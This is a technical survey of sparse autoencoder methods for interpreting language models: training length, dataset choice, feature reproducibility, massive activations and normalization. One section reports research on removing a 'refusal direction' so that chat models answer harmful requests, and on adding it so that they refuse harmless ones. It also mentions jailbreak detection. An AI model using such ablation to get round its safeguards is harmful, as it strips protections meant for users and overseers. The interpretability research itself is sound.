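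*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied the length of training inputs. The paper introduces SAEs that learn a persistence coefficient for each feature, to separate features with short and long timescales. The researchers trained SAEs for layer 8 of Pythia-160M on inputs of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens, with roughly the same number of tokens per training update. The median coefficient was 0.122 with 32-token inputs and 0.151 with 512-token inputs, and the 95th percentile was 0.394 and 0.502, respectively. The researchers considered these changes marginal and used 256 tokens in their main experiments.

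As the researchers point out, the changes are small compared with the differences between features. But the 95th percentile rose by 27%, which could matter in a study of the most persistent features. The experiment also shows only how training length affects the coefficients, not how well an SAE trained on 256 tokens reconstructs activations at position 1,000, which is the question Marks raised.

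### Claims a short-input score can support

Bloom's scores support claims about the first 128 positions of text similar to OpenWebText. That is enough for many circuit studies, since prompts like the sentence about Alice and Bob are far shorter. Dooms and Wilhelm's tests on sequences of up to six tokens also fall within this range.

The scores don't support claims about whole documents. In an input of 1,024 tokens, seven-eighths of the positions come after the first 128. If an SAE raises the cross-entropy by 0.03 at each of the first 128 positions and by 3 at each later one, the average rise is 0.03 for inputs of 128 tokens, 1.5 for 256 and 2.6 for 1,024. A single average is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the test inputs.

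The same limit applies to feature labels. Bloom took each feature's example texts from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, so they could not have shown the arrow feature activating on "leep" at a later position. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, now lists a context size of 128 for the layer 0 SAE, so users can at least see which positions it was trained on.

Bloom's scores also come from replacing activations at one layer at a time, while some circuit studies use SAEs at several layers. Within the first 100 positions, Anders found that replacing an early layer's activations with an SAE reconstruction tended to increase the reconstruction error of SAEs in later layers.

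Commenters on Anders's post disagreed about what the results mean for using SAEs to detect dangerous behaviour that a model shows only in unfamiliar situations. One saw the results as further evidence that SAEs become unreliable even slightly outside their training conditions, but was encouraged that some still worked up to about position 200. Another replied that an unfamiliar situation doesn't necessarily produce unfamiliar activations. The reverse can also happen, since GPT-2's activations past position 128 are unfamiliar to these SAEs even when the text is ordinary.

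## A refusal feature that appears only with chat data

The GPT-2 SAEs failed at positions that their training inputs never reached. An SAE can also miss a concept that its training text rarely contains. In 2024, researchers compared two SAEs for the same layer of a chat model. The SAE trained on chat logs had a clear feature for refusing harmful requests, but the one trained on general text did not.

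### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream x at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. For each layer and position, they computed

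r = (average x on harmful instructions) − (average x on harmless instructions)

What the two groups have in common mostly cancels out. The researchers tested all these candidates on further instructions and kept the one that controlled refusals best.

Removing this direction from the residual stream at every layer and position made the models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. With the direction added, Gemma 7B responded to a request for three health benefits of yoga by saying that yoga could be dangerous.

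*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of requests the model can't fulfil. It finds that the directions differ, although steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. The single direction may therefore not fully explain the mechanism, but it is still a useful test for an SAE because researchers seldom know in advance a direction that the model uses.

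### Two SAEs for one model

The 2024 experiment used Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, which has 24 layers. The researchers trained one SAE on the Pile and one on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with various chat models. Both SAEs took the residual stream entering layer 13 as input and had 32,768 features. Each was trained on 400 million tokens with the same hyperparameters.

Chat models receive text in a template, with special marker tokens around the user's message and the reply. The researchers applied Qwen's template to both datasets, wrapping each Pile document as if a user had typed it, although a web page in the template is still not a request. The refusal direction comes from the end of the prompt, where the marker tokens are, so without the template the Pile SAE could have failed just because it had never been trained on those tokens.

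Another formatting choice is whether to keep conversations separate. SAE training usually joins texts and cuts the result into equal blocks, so the model may process one conversation with part of an unrelated one before it. When Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) kept conversations separate in *Breaking the Block*, the reconstruction error of their SAEs fell from 5.20 to 0.65 on a logarithmic scale.

On the usual measures, each Qwen SAE did better on its own kind of text:

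| SAE trained on | Tested on | Active features per token | Variance explained | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Chat logs | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| Pile | Chat logs | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
| Chat logs | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |

On chat logs, the Pile SAE explains about six percentage points less variance than the SAE trained on chat data. This gap is moderate, and it doesn't show which concepts the Pile SAE is missing.

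### Rebuilding the direction from features

The researchers calculated r from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They then passed the same activations through each SAE and took the difference between the average reconstructions. Since x̂ = Dz + b, the offset b cancels:

r̂ = D(z̄ on harmful instructions − z̄ on harmless instructions)

Each feature contributes its own direction, multiplied by how much stronger the feature is on harmful instructions. The relative error ‖r − r̂‖² / ‖r‖² is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 when r̂ is zero. The chat SAE had a clearly lower error, and its r̂ was closer in direction to r.

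To see how few features are enough, the researchers kept only those with the largest differences and refitted their weights. A single feature from the chat SAE came closer to r than 32 features from the Pile SAE did. They also read the texts on which the top three features of each SAE were most active, all taken from the chat logs:

| SAE | Difference (harmful − harmless) | Where the feature is active |
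|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 1.55 | Markers at the end of a harmful request |
| Chat logs | 0.92 | The same, often for sexual content |
| Chat logs | −0.79 | Markers at the end of a harmless request |
| Pile | 1.18 | Markers, often after a reply |
| Pile | 0.99 | Line breaks and some markers, often in text about chemistry |
| Pile | −0.84 | Markers at the end of a harmless request |

For the steering test, they chose the feature in each SAE whose direction was closest to r. They then removed that direction throughout the model, as Arditi and colleagues had done with r. In the chat SAE, this was the first feature in the table. In the Pile SAE, it was a feature that responded to mentions of harm in general, with words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" activating it. On 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat feature prevented more refusals than removing the Pile feature, and slightly more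 than removing r itself.

The small advantage over r shouldn't carry much weight, because the score measures only whether the model refuses. A useless answer to a harmful request also counts as a success. The researchers read some of the answers to check that the model still worked, and noted that a model this small often gives poor answers.

### What the missing feature says about the model

Qwen's activations contain a single direction that controls refusals, and an SAE the same size as the Pile SAE can represent it well with one feature when trained on chat data. The Pile SAE lacks such a feature because of its training data. A researcher with only that SAE could easily have concluded, wrongly, that Qwen has no compact representation of refusal.

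Two more SAEs support this reading. The researchers trained both on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training, using the Pile for one and chat logs for the other. The base-model SAE trained on chat logs reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model version.

The replies in the chat logs weren't essential either. An SAE trained on just 100 million tokens, all from users' messages, also beat the Pile SAE on this test, so what the Pile lacked was probably in the users' requests.

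The researchers' explanation is that harmful requests are too rare in the Pile for an SAE with 32,768 features to learn one for them. A rough rule from work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model, is that an SAE is more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency reaches about one divided by the number of features in use. For the Qwen SAEs, that would be about once in 33,000 tokens. General talk of violence may well be that common in the Pile, but requests to an assistant for help with it presumably aren't.

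The researchers called their results preliminary. They trained only one SAE on each dataset, so some of the difference could come from the seed or the sparsity setting. Those factors probably don't explain the whole gap between one feature and 32, but the researchers tested only one small model and one SAE design.

The choice of text was made openly. In an update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues write that the chat-model SAEs in the first Gemma Scope release were also trained on pretraining text formatted as user prompts. The Qwen project began after one of its researchers noticed that a Gemma Scope SAE spread the refusal direction over many features.

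### Dictionaries for a single subject

If general text leaves out important concepts, an analyst can train an SAE on text about the subject of interest. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) did this for medicine in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, training SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. Their SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at every sparsity level.

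The dictionaries also differed in content. The medical SAEs had features for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, while typical Gemma Scope features were for the word "often" or the articles "a" and "an". Automatic description scores were higher overall for the medical SAEs, but these scores don't measure how useful a feature is to a doctor. For example, the feature for "often" scored 0.98, while the one for taste sensations scored 0.94.

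O'Neill and colleagues conclude that SAEs of reasonable size can learn all the features a subject requires. Their evidence is that less of the remaining reconstruction error is linearly predictable from the activations, which suggests that fewer simple features are missing but doesn't show that none are. About 94% of the examples in the medical text also come from one collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and such uniform text may be easier to reconstruct. The narrower subject did not remove surface features either. One of the medical examples is a "lapse" feature, which is active on a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus.

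### More text of the same kind

Both Qwen SAEs were trained on the same amount of text, so the amount can't explain their difference. The amount of training text still affects which features an SAE learns. The table gives fuller results from Ghosh and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B. A feature counts as shared with the SAE trained on 500 million tokens only if its encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of a feature in that SAE.

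| Training tokens | Shared features, ReLU SAE | Shared features, BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction was already close to the full-data result at 25 million tokens, so good reconstruction scores are weak evidence that an SAE has learned a stable set of features. A looser match, in which the encoder and decoder agree on a feature's partner, can also mislead. They agreed for 66.6% of features in the 5-million-token BatchTopK SAE, but such agreement may mean little. In the ReLU SAEs, a feature for medical topics, particularly cancer, was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

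Even the strict percentages may overstate how many features the two dictionaries share. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same initial weights, and SAEs with different seeds would probably share fewer features.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two SAEs will converge on the same features as the data grows if they use the same preprocessing and draw on the same population of activations, and if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique. The Pile and the chat logs are different populations, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that more Pile text would produce the chat SAE's features.

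### One concept split into many features

Training an SAE on narrow text may have a drawback. When a reader of the Qwen report asked what would happen if an SAE trained only on examples of refusal, one of the researchers guessed that it would split concepts further, because an SAE with few concepts to learn can use its spare features for particular combinations of them.

The sparsity penalty rewards this. Suppose a request for a weapon produces the activation u + v, where u stands for "harmful request", v stands for "weapons", and both are perpendicular directions of length one. The SAE can represent it in two ways:

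| Features used | Strengths | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| u and v separately | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| One combined feature, (u + v)/√2 | √2 | 1.41λ |

Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the combined feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. With enough spare features, the SAE could learn separate ones for harmful requests about topics such as weapons, drugs and fraud, and none for harmful requests in general. The analyst would again fail to find a single refusal feature, this time because the data was too narrow.

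The chat SAE may already show a little of this, since the harmful requests that activate its second feature often involve sexual content. But that feature could also reflect a real distinction in the model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* used SAEs to explain its results and found a shared core of refusal features and others specific to particular categories.

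O'Neill and colleagues expect the opposite, that narrow text will reduce splitting. Their main results cover reconstruction, feature descriptions and the remaining error, but don't measure how many features share a concept, so the question is still open. The answer probably depends on how wide the SAE is relative to the variety of its text.

### Larger models

The closest test on a larger model gave a less encouraging result. Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including those with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around refusals). A linear probe on the residual stream was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts that were not in its training data. The best single SAE feature did much worse, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

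Training the SAE on chat data helped less in a second measurement. Smith and colleagues trained probes on the SAEs' full reconstructions and tested them on the unfamiliar prompts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score was 0.048 lower with the original SAE than with the real activations, and 0.039 lower with the chat-trained SAE. Both reconstructions were therefore missing some information about harmful intent. Harmful intent also differs from refusal, because a request is still harmful when a jailbreak succeeds and the model complies.

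Smith and colleagues found no clear advantage in training a chat SAE from scratch over adapting an existing one, and they recommend adapting, which takes less compute. But adapting an SAE may not produce new features. In an experiment on Gemma 2B with 1 to 10 million tokens of school and college textbooks, adaptation improved reconstruction but left the encoder almost unchanged, so the features kept their old interpretations.

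McDougall and colleagues nevertheless chose adaptation for Gemma Scope 2. They took SAEs trained on pretraining text and trained them further on replies that the Gemma 3 chat models wrote to prompts from LmSys-Chat-1M and another public collection. Google DeepMind (2025) lists refusal among the behaviours that researchers can study with these tools.

Very wide SAEs might not need chat data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the GPT-4o base model with 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. When applied to chat versions of the model, it yielded features that influence misbehaviour. In Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAEs were also trained without chat-formatted text, researchers looked for the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in reply to a request for drug-making instructions. That feature was active on text about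 drugs, card theft and violence, and on slurs, so it resembles the Pile SAE's general harm feature more than the chat SAE's refusal feature.

The Qwen researchers proposed repeating their tests on the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, which come in several widths up to about a million features. If the refusal direction became easy to reconstruct as the width grew, the Pile SAE's size would have been part of the problem. If the direction stayed spread over many features, training on general text would be the more likely cause.

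## Activation normalization and the first token

Two SAEs can learn different features even when they share a model, layer, text and training settings. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the seed for their initial weights. For an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the 131,000 features in one SAE also appeared in the other. For an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the overlap was 42%.

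SAEs list their features in arbitrary order, so Paulo and Belrose matched each feature with exactly one partner in the other dictionary, choosing the pairs that maximized the average similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

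Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained with nine different seeds and found that about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of the unmatched features still had accurate descriptions, such as one for the wording of disclaimers and court documents. They concluded that an SAE offers one useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a list of the features the model really uses.

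Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope release had started from the same seed. Another team had matched features between neighbouring layers of those SAEs with good results, and Paulo and Belrose think those results probably depended on the shared seed.

Paulo and Belrose don't state in their main text whether they normalized the activations or kept the first token of each input. Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that these choices can determine which features look important and how good an SAE appears to be.

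### Massive activations

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from earlier work, under which a model has massive activations if its largest activation has a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. These values usually occur in a few fixed dimensions and on a few tokens, such as the first token, punctuation, or words with little meaning of their own, like "of". They appear in the early layers, stay almost constant through the middle of the network, and shrink near the end.

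Attention in later layers concentrates on the tokens that carry these values, which Gao and colleagues describe as "attention resting states". Some models can't work without the values. When Owen and colleagues set the massive values in Llama 2 7B to zero, its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among) rose from 5 to almost 9,000. When they replaced the values with their average instead, the perplexity didn't change. This suggests that the values have to be large but contain almost no information about the particular text. Other models depend on them much less. Setting them to zero in Gemma 2 9B raised the perplexity only from 6.4 to 7.1.

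A few such tokens can dominate the variance of a whole data set. Suppose 1% of activations sit 100 units away from the others along one direction, and all other variation adds up to a variance of 1. The gap alone contributes

0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99

so 99% of the variance lies along that direction. Statisticians call the direction of greatest variance the first principal component. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, it had between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

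They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features on five million tokens of Wikipedia text, usually with five seeds per model. They then ranked the features by ablation, setting each one to zero in the reconstruction and measuring how much the model's cross-entropy rose. They counted a feature as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any decoder direction in the other SAE, which is a looser rule than Paulo and Belrose's.

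In GPT-2, the most important features were harder to find again in another run than randomly chosen ones, the opposite of what one would expect. About 47 of the 50 most important features had no match, whereas about 27 of 50 random features would have had none.

### How features cancel

The explanation is that an SAE can reconstruct a single strong direction in many ways. Consider an activation of (100, 0), where the first entry is the first principal component and the second is some other direction in which this activation has nothing. One feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 100 reconstructs it perfectly. Two features with directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) do so as well:

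100 · (0.5, 0.87) + 100 · (0.5, −0.87) = (100, 0)

The second entries cancel. TopK limits how many features are active but not how strongly they activate, so both solutions are equally good under the training objective.

Removing only the first feature of the pair changes the reconstruction to (50, −87), which halves the first component and adds a large false value in the second. The squared error is 10,000, the same as if both features were removed, but three-quarters of it lies outside the first component. Each feature therefore looks very important when an analyst ablates it alone.

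Another run might use a third direction for the cancellation instead of the second. Its two features would reconstruct the activation just as well, but their cosine similarity with the features from the first run would be only 0.25. By the 0.7 rule, the two runs would share no features. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many exact solutions of this kind exist.

They also looked for the cancellation in trained SAEs. For each of the 50 most important features, they removed only the part of its contribution outside the first component, which leaves the SAE's reconstruction of that component intact. In GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5 7B, this caused 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole feature. The share was lower in Pythia-6.9B (78%) and Llama 3.1 8B (71%), so broken cancellation explains most but not all of the damage in those models.

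Only a few features are responsible. Delisle and Tan call a feature a tile if it points partly, but not mainly, along the first component. Each model has between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its working features, and at most 2.6% of them recur in another run. Some SAEs also have one or two features that point mostly along the component, and these always recur.

### The error outside the first component

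The same component also distorts the FVU, the fraction of variance an SAE leaves unexplained. Let V be the total variance of the activations and w₁ the first component's share of it, so that the other directions have a variance of (1 − w₁)V. Let E₁ be the SAE's average squared error along the first component, and E₂ its error in all other directions. Then

FVU = (E₁ + E₂) / V

FVU outside the component = E₂ / ((1 − w₁)V)

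The SAEs reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, and E₁ is less than 0.3% of the total error. Leaving it out and dividing the second line by the first gives

FVU outside the component / FVU ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

In Qwen2.5 7B, w₁ is 0.99888, so the factor is 1/0.00112, or about 890. The reported FVU is 0.00037, which means the SAE explains 99.96% of the variance. Multiplying 0.00037 by 890 gives 0.33, so the SAE leaves 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. Delisle and Tan also measured this error directly, and the formula was accurate to within 0.2% in every model they checked.

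| Model | First component's share | Unexplained, all variance | Unexplained, outside the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% |

Qwen's SAE is the worst of the four outside the first component, yet it ranks first by explained variance, the usual score, with an error 180 times smaller than Gemma's. Comparing explained variance between models, or between layers of one model, can therefore be very misleading unless the report also gives w₁.

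Qwen and GPT-2 both depend heavily on the first component, so researchers can't simply discard it as noise. Deleting it from Qwen's residual stream raised the cross-entropy from 2.6 to 8.4, and replacing it with its average at each token position still left the cross-entropy at 4.4. In GPT-2, deleting it raised the cross-entropy by 0.8, but replacing it with its positional average added only 0.004. The component therefore contains little besides position in GPT-2, while position explains much less of it in Qwen.

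### Training without the component

Delisle and Tan's remedy, which they call bypass, subtracts the first component before the SAE receives the activation and adds it back to the reconstruction. The language model still gets the large values it needs, and the SAE doesn't have to reconstruct them.

| Model | Top 50 shared, standard | Top 50 shared, bypass | All features shared, standard | All features shared, bypass |
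|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73.0% | 46.6% | 44.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 92.0% | 62.9% | 58.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0% | 95.5% | 62.4% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.0% | 99.5% | 47.8% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 66.2% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.0% | 94.5% | 58.1% | 60.6% |

Before bypass, the 50 most important features were less reproducible than the average feature in seven of the ten models. In those seven, bypass raised the sharing rate of the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Sharing across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%.

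Paulo and Belrose's general claim therefore still holds, because SAEs with different seeds learn many different features. But the most important features seemed to be the least reproducible only because of how the SAEs reconstructed one direction.

Bypass also improved the SAEs. On tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features on directions related to the first component. With bypass, the error outside that component fell by 34% in Qwen and by 1–5% in the other models. Bypass stores one extra number per token, but an SAE with 63 active features plus that number kept 68–99% of the improvement in the four models where Delisle and Tan tested it.

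Researchers who already have an SAE can leave it unchanged and exclude from the importance ranking any features that are even slightly aligned with the first component. This excludes 0.7–3.9% of the features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recur in another run.

A more reproducible ranking isn't always more useful. Automatic descriptions of the top features became more accurate in GPT-2, Qwen and the three Pythia models tested, but less accurate in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Classifiers built on 20 SAE features, with strengths averaged over each text, did about equally well with and without bypass, and the average difference was below one percentage point in every model.

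In their steering test, Delisle and Tan chose five features from the top 50 and tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by copying those features' strengths from another sentence. Switching from the standard ranking to bypass raised the success rate from 0% to 7% in GPT-2, 38% in Pythia-1.4B and 2% in Qwen. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate was about 64% either way.

The size of the original problem also depends on how the analyst ablates a feature. Of the ablation methods, setting a feature to zero most disrupts a pair of features that cancel. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each nonzero activation of a feature with another nonzero value that it takes elsewhere, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred without any correction, compared with only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's.

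### Adding an L1 penalty

Paulo and Belrose had noticed that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agree more between seeds than TopK SAEs do. The cancelling pair suggests one reason. The two features have a total strength of 200, while a single feature along the first component needs only 100. In general, features at an angle θ to the component need a total strength of

100 / cos θ

so a penalty on strength favours features that point straight along it.

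Delisle and Tan tested this by adding an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2. Sharing among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The average number of active features fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and the error outside the first component didn't get worse. Older ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had sharing rates of 95–100% among their top 50 in all eight models tested.

But with the penalty, the number of features partly aligned with the component rose from 65 to about 1,300, whereas the argument predicts a fall. Of these features, 72% now recurred in other runs. Different runs apparently divided the component among many features in similar ways, rather than assigning it to one.

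Massive activations also can't explain most of the difference Paulo and Belrose found between L1 and TopK. In GPT-2, 78% of all features recurred with ReLU and L1, and 47% recurred with TopK. With the first component removed, the figures were 82% and 44%.

The penalty can fail badly under slightly different settings. In another GPT-2 experiment, which also clipped gradients during training, the same penalty left the median SAE with 53 working features and an average of 0.05 active features per token. Outside the first component, this SAE did no better than always outputting the average activation. Yet its overall FVU was 0.046, so by the usual measure it explained more than 95% of the variance.

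### Dropping the first token

Since massive activations often occur on the first token, leaving that token out might be an easier remedy. Delisle and Tan checked this by recalculating the first component's share of the variance without the first position. The table shows their results for inputs of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | BOS token added | All positions | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|---|
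| GPT-2 | No | 96.66% | 3.89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 96.59% | 2.85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 98.24% | 91.25% |
| Pythia-1.4B | No | 95.65% | 91.60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 99.87% | 99.68% |

Dropping the first position almost eliminates the problem in GPT-2 but has almost no effect in Qwen. In Llama, it works if the tokenizer adds a BOS token and largely fails otherwise. With a BOS token, nearly all of Llama's massive activations seem to be on that token. Without one, they presumably occur on tokens after the first.

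For a Llama model, "we excluded the first token" isn't enough information. Papers also differ in whether they include the BOS token. According to Owen and colleagues, the study that introduced massive activations left it out by default, although most models normally receive one. Owen and colleagues tested their models with and without it.

An instruction to drop the first position can also fail, as it did with Gemma 2 2B. With a BOS token, the first component accounted for 76.5% of the variance. Dropping the first position reduced this only to 66.7%, but dropping all special tokens reduced it to 14.9%. A likely reason is that Gemma's tokenizer adds padding before short inputs, so the first position is often padding and the BOS token comes later. Without a BOS token, the component accounted for only 8.8% of the variance before any positions were dropped.

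The first token also affects the importance ranking directly. Without retraining their GPT-2 SAEs, Delisle and Tan left out the first position when calculating how much each ablation raised the loss. Sharing among the top 50 features rose from 5.5% to 70%. A researcher who routinely skips the first token when scoring features might never notice the problem in GPT-2 but probably would in Qwen.

The length of the test inputs also matters, because longer inputs contain fewer first tokens per thousand tokens. For a publicly released Pythia-160M SAE, the reported FVU was 2.4% on inputs of 128 tokens and 11.9% on inputs of 2,049. Most of this fivefold increase comes from a smaller denominator, the total variance, rather than from worse reconstruction. The error outside the first component fell slightly, from 19.4% to 17.8%.

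### Normalization in released SAEs

Many public SAEs avoid the most severe form of this problem because their developers rescaled or filtered the activations, though sometimes for other reasons. Delisle and Tan compared several releases by dividing the error outside the first component by the total error. A ratio of 1 means that the usual score does not understate the error outside the first component.

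For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation to length one. They found that the first token's activation in most layers of GPT-2 small is more than ten times longer than those of other tokens, and they suspected that normalization matters mainly because it gives first tokens less weight. Delisle and Tan's comparison supports this. For the same SAE, the ratio was 10.9 when they measured errors on the original activations and 1.03 on the normalized ones.

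However, normalization doesn't remove the first token's effect on the dictionary. Gao and colleagues always found a first-token feature among the three most frequently active features of their GPT-2 SAEs, and it always seemed to have a counterpart pointing in nearly the opposite direction. They guessed that such opposite features cancel each other's unwanted activations and are a symptom of imperfect training.

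Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) instead divided all activations by a single number so that their average squared length was one. This makes it easier to use the same training settings for different layers, but an activation a hundred times longer than its neighbours stays a hundred times longer. *Gemma Scope* also excluded BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens from training and scoring, which probably protects its SAEs. The median ratio for these SAEs was about 1.05, although it reached 1.56 at layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B. For the newer Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, the median was 2.1, even though Delisle and Tan excluded the same special tokens.

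The Qwen Scope SAEs show what a missing detail can cost. Their developers removed activations of extreme length from the training data but didn't specify the cutoff. Delisle and Tan therefore tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length on SAEs for three layers of Qwen3-8B-Base:

| Layer | Ratio, all tokens | Cutoff of 5 or 10 | Cutoff of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 175–220 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
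| 18 | 92–105 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 30 | 4.0 | 1.09 | 4.0 |

At layers 7 and 18, all three cutoffs remove the same 0.8% of tokens, so it doesn't matter that the cutoff is unreported. At layer 30, the highest cutoff removes no tokens, so the problem remains.

Users who don't know about the filter may get a good score for a very bad reconstruction. One of the layer 18 SAEs has an FVU of 0.33 with the filter and a better 0.23 on all tokens. But on all tokens, its squared error outside the first component is 21 times the variance there.

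The filter also matters when someone inserts the reconstructions into the model. Delisle and Tan trained their own SAEs with a length filter, then used them on every token, including those the filter would have excluded. GPT-2's cross-entropy was 5.3 with such an SAE and 4.1 with a standard one. An SAE trained without the longest activations is usable only if the user doesn't replace those activations with reconstructions.

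### Whitening

Whitening goes further than rescaling each activation and tries to give every direction the same variance. If λᵢ is the variance along principal component i, it divides that component by

√(λᵢ + ε)

The small constant ε prevents excessive scaling of directions with almost no variance. After training, the analyst reverses the operation to restore the original scale. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work in which whitening improved classifiers built on SAE features but worsened reconstruction.

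Their results for Qwen2.5 7B show how both can happen. Whitening reduced the error outside the first component by 39.4%, and bypass, with the same total of 64 numbers per token, reduced it by 37.6%. The language model did about equally well with either SAE, and better than with a standard one. But whitening more than doubled the total FVU, from 0.0004 to 0.001, because the SAE no longer prioritized the first component. Anyone choosing between the whitened and standard SAEs by explained variance would therefore pick the standard one.

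The two methods may have similar effects here because of the value of ε. Delisle and Tan set it to one ten-thousandth of the first component's variance, far more than the variance of most of Qwen's other components. Those components are all divided by nearly the same number, so their proportions hardly change. But the first component's share of the variance falls from 99.9% to roughly 10%.

The advantage doesn't carry over to every model. In GPT-2, whitening reduced the error outside the component by less than 2% and slightly worsened the model's predictions. Subtracting the mean of each activation's entries and then rescaling the activation to length one made little difference to the error outside the component in GPT-2, on the original scale, but raised it by almost half in Qwen.

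### Cosine scores

Ordinary differences in activation length may also matter. A standard SAE encoder scores a feature by taking the dot product of the activation and the feature's encoder direction, so doubling the activation's length doubles the score. Most current language models, however, divide out the length before each layer reads the residual stream. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, therefore argue that the SAE measures something that has little effect on the model. When they swapped the directions of two tokens' activations, the model's predictions changed 219 times as much as when they swapped the lengths.

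They replaced the usual score with

score = eᵇ · ‖x‖ᵃ · cos(x, w) + c

where x is the activation after subtracting the SAE's offset, w is the feature's encoder direction, and a, b and c are learned. With a = 1, this is the standard score up to a constant factor, and with a = 0, length has no effect. Training was free to choose either. For layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, it settled on 0.26 when all features had the same a. When each feature had its own, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

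Both types of SAE explained 77% of the variance. Naihin and Stambler then tested how well the best single feature could classify texts on eight tasks, such as identifying the language. Average accuracy was 66.7% with standard SAEs and 81.3% with the cosine version.

Most of the standard SAE's features had no counterpart in the cosine SAE, and 86% of these features' activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. When Naihin and Stambler used only features both SAEs had learned, the gap shrank to 2 points. Much of the standard SAE's dictionary seems to represent vector length.

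However, the standard SAE was 3.5 points better at classifying sentiment, where the length of the activation vector may contain useful information. The cosine SAE lost its advantage in the deep layers of models that use LayerNorm, an older kind of normalization, including Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B. On Gemma 2 2B, its gain was only 3.4 points. A language model judge rated about a fifth of the features interpretable in both types of SAE, so the cosine SAE improved classification but not the quality of descriptions.

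Massive activations probably don't explain the whole gain. When Delisle and Tan's classifiers used feature strengths averaged over each text, removing the first component changed their average accuracy by at most 2.6 points in any model, even with a single feature. With 20 features taken from the last token only, the largest change was 5.9 points, in Pythia-160M. This is only indirect evidence, because the two studies used different models, SAE types and tasks, and neither compares bypass with cosine scoring.

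### Subspaces that recur

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked what happens to a feature that disappears when the seed changes. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and, for each feature, counted how many of the other 95 SAEs also contained it. About half of the features recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth recurred in at most 5%.

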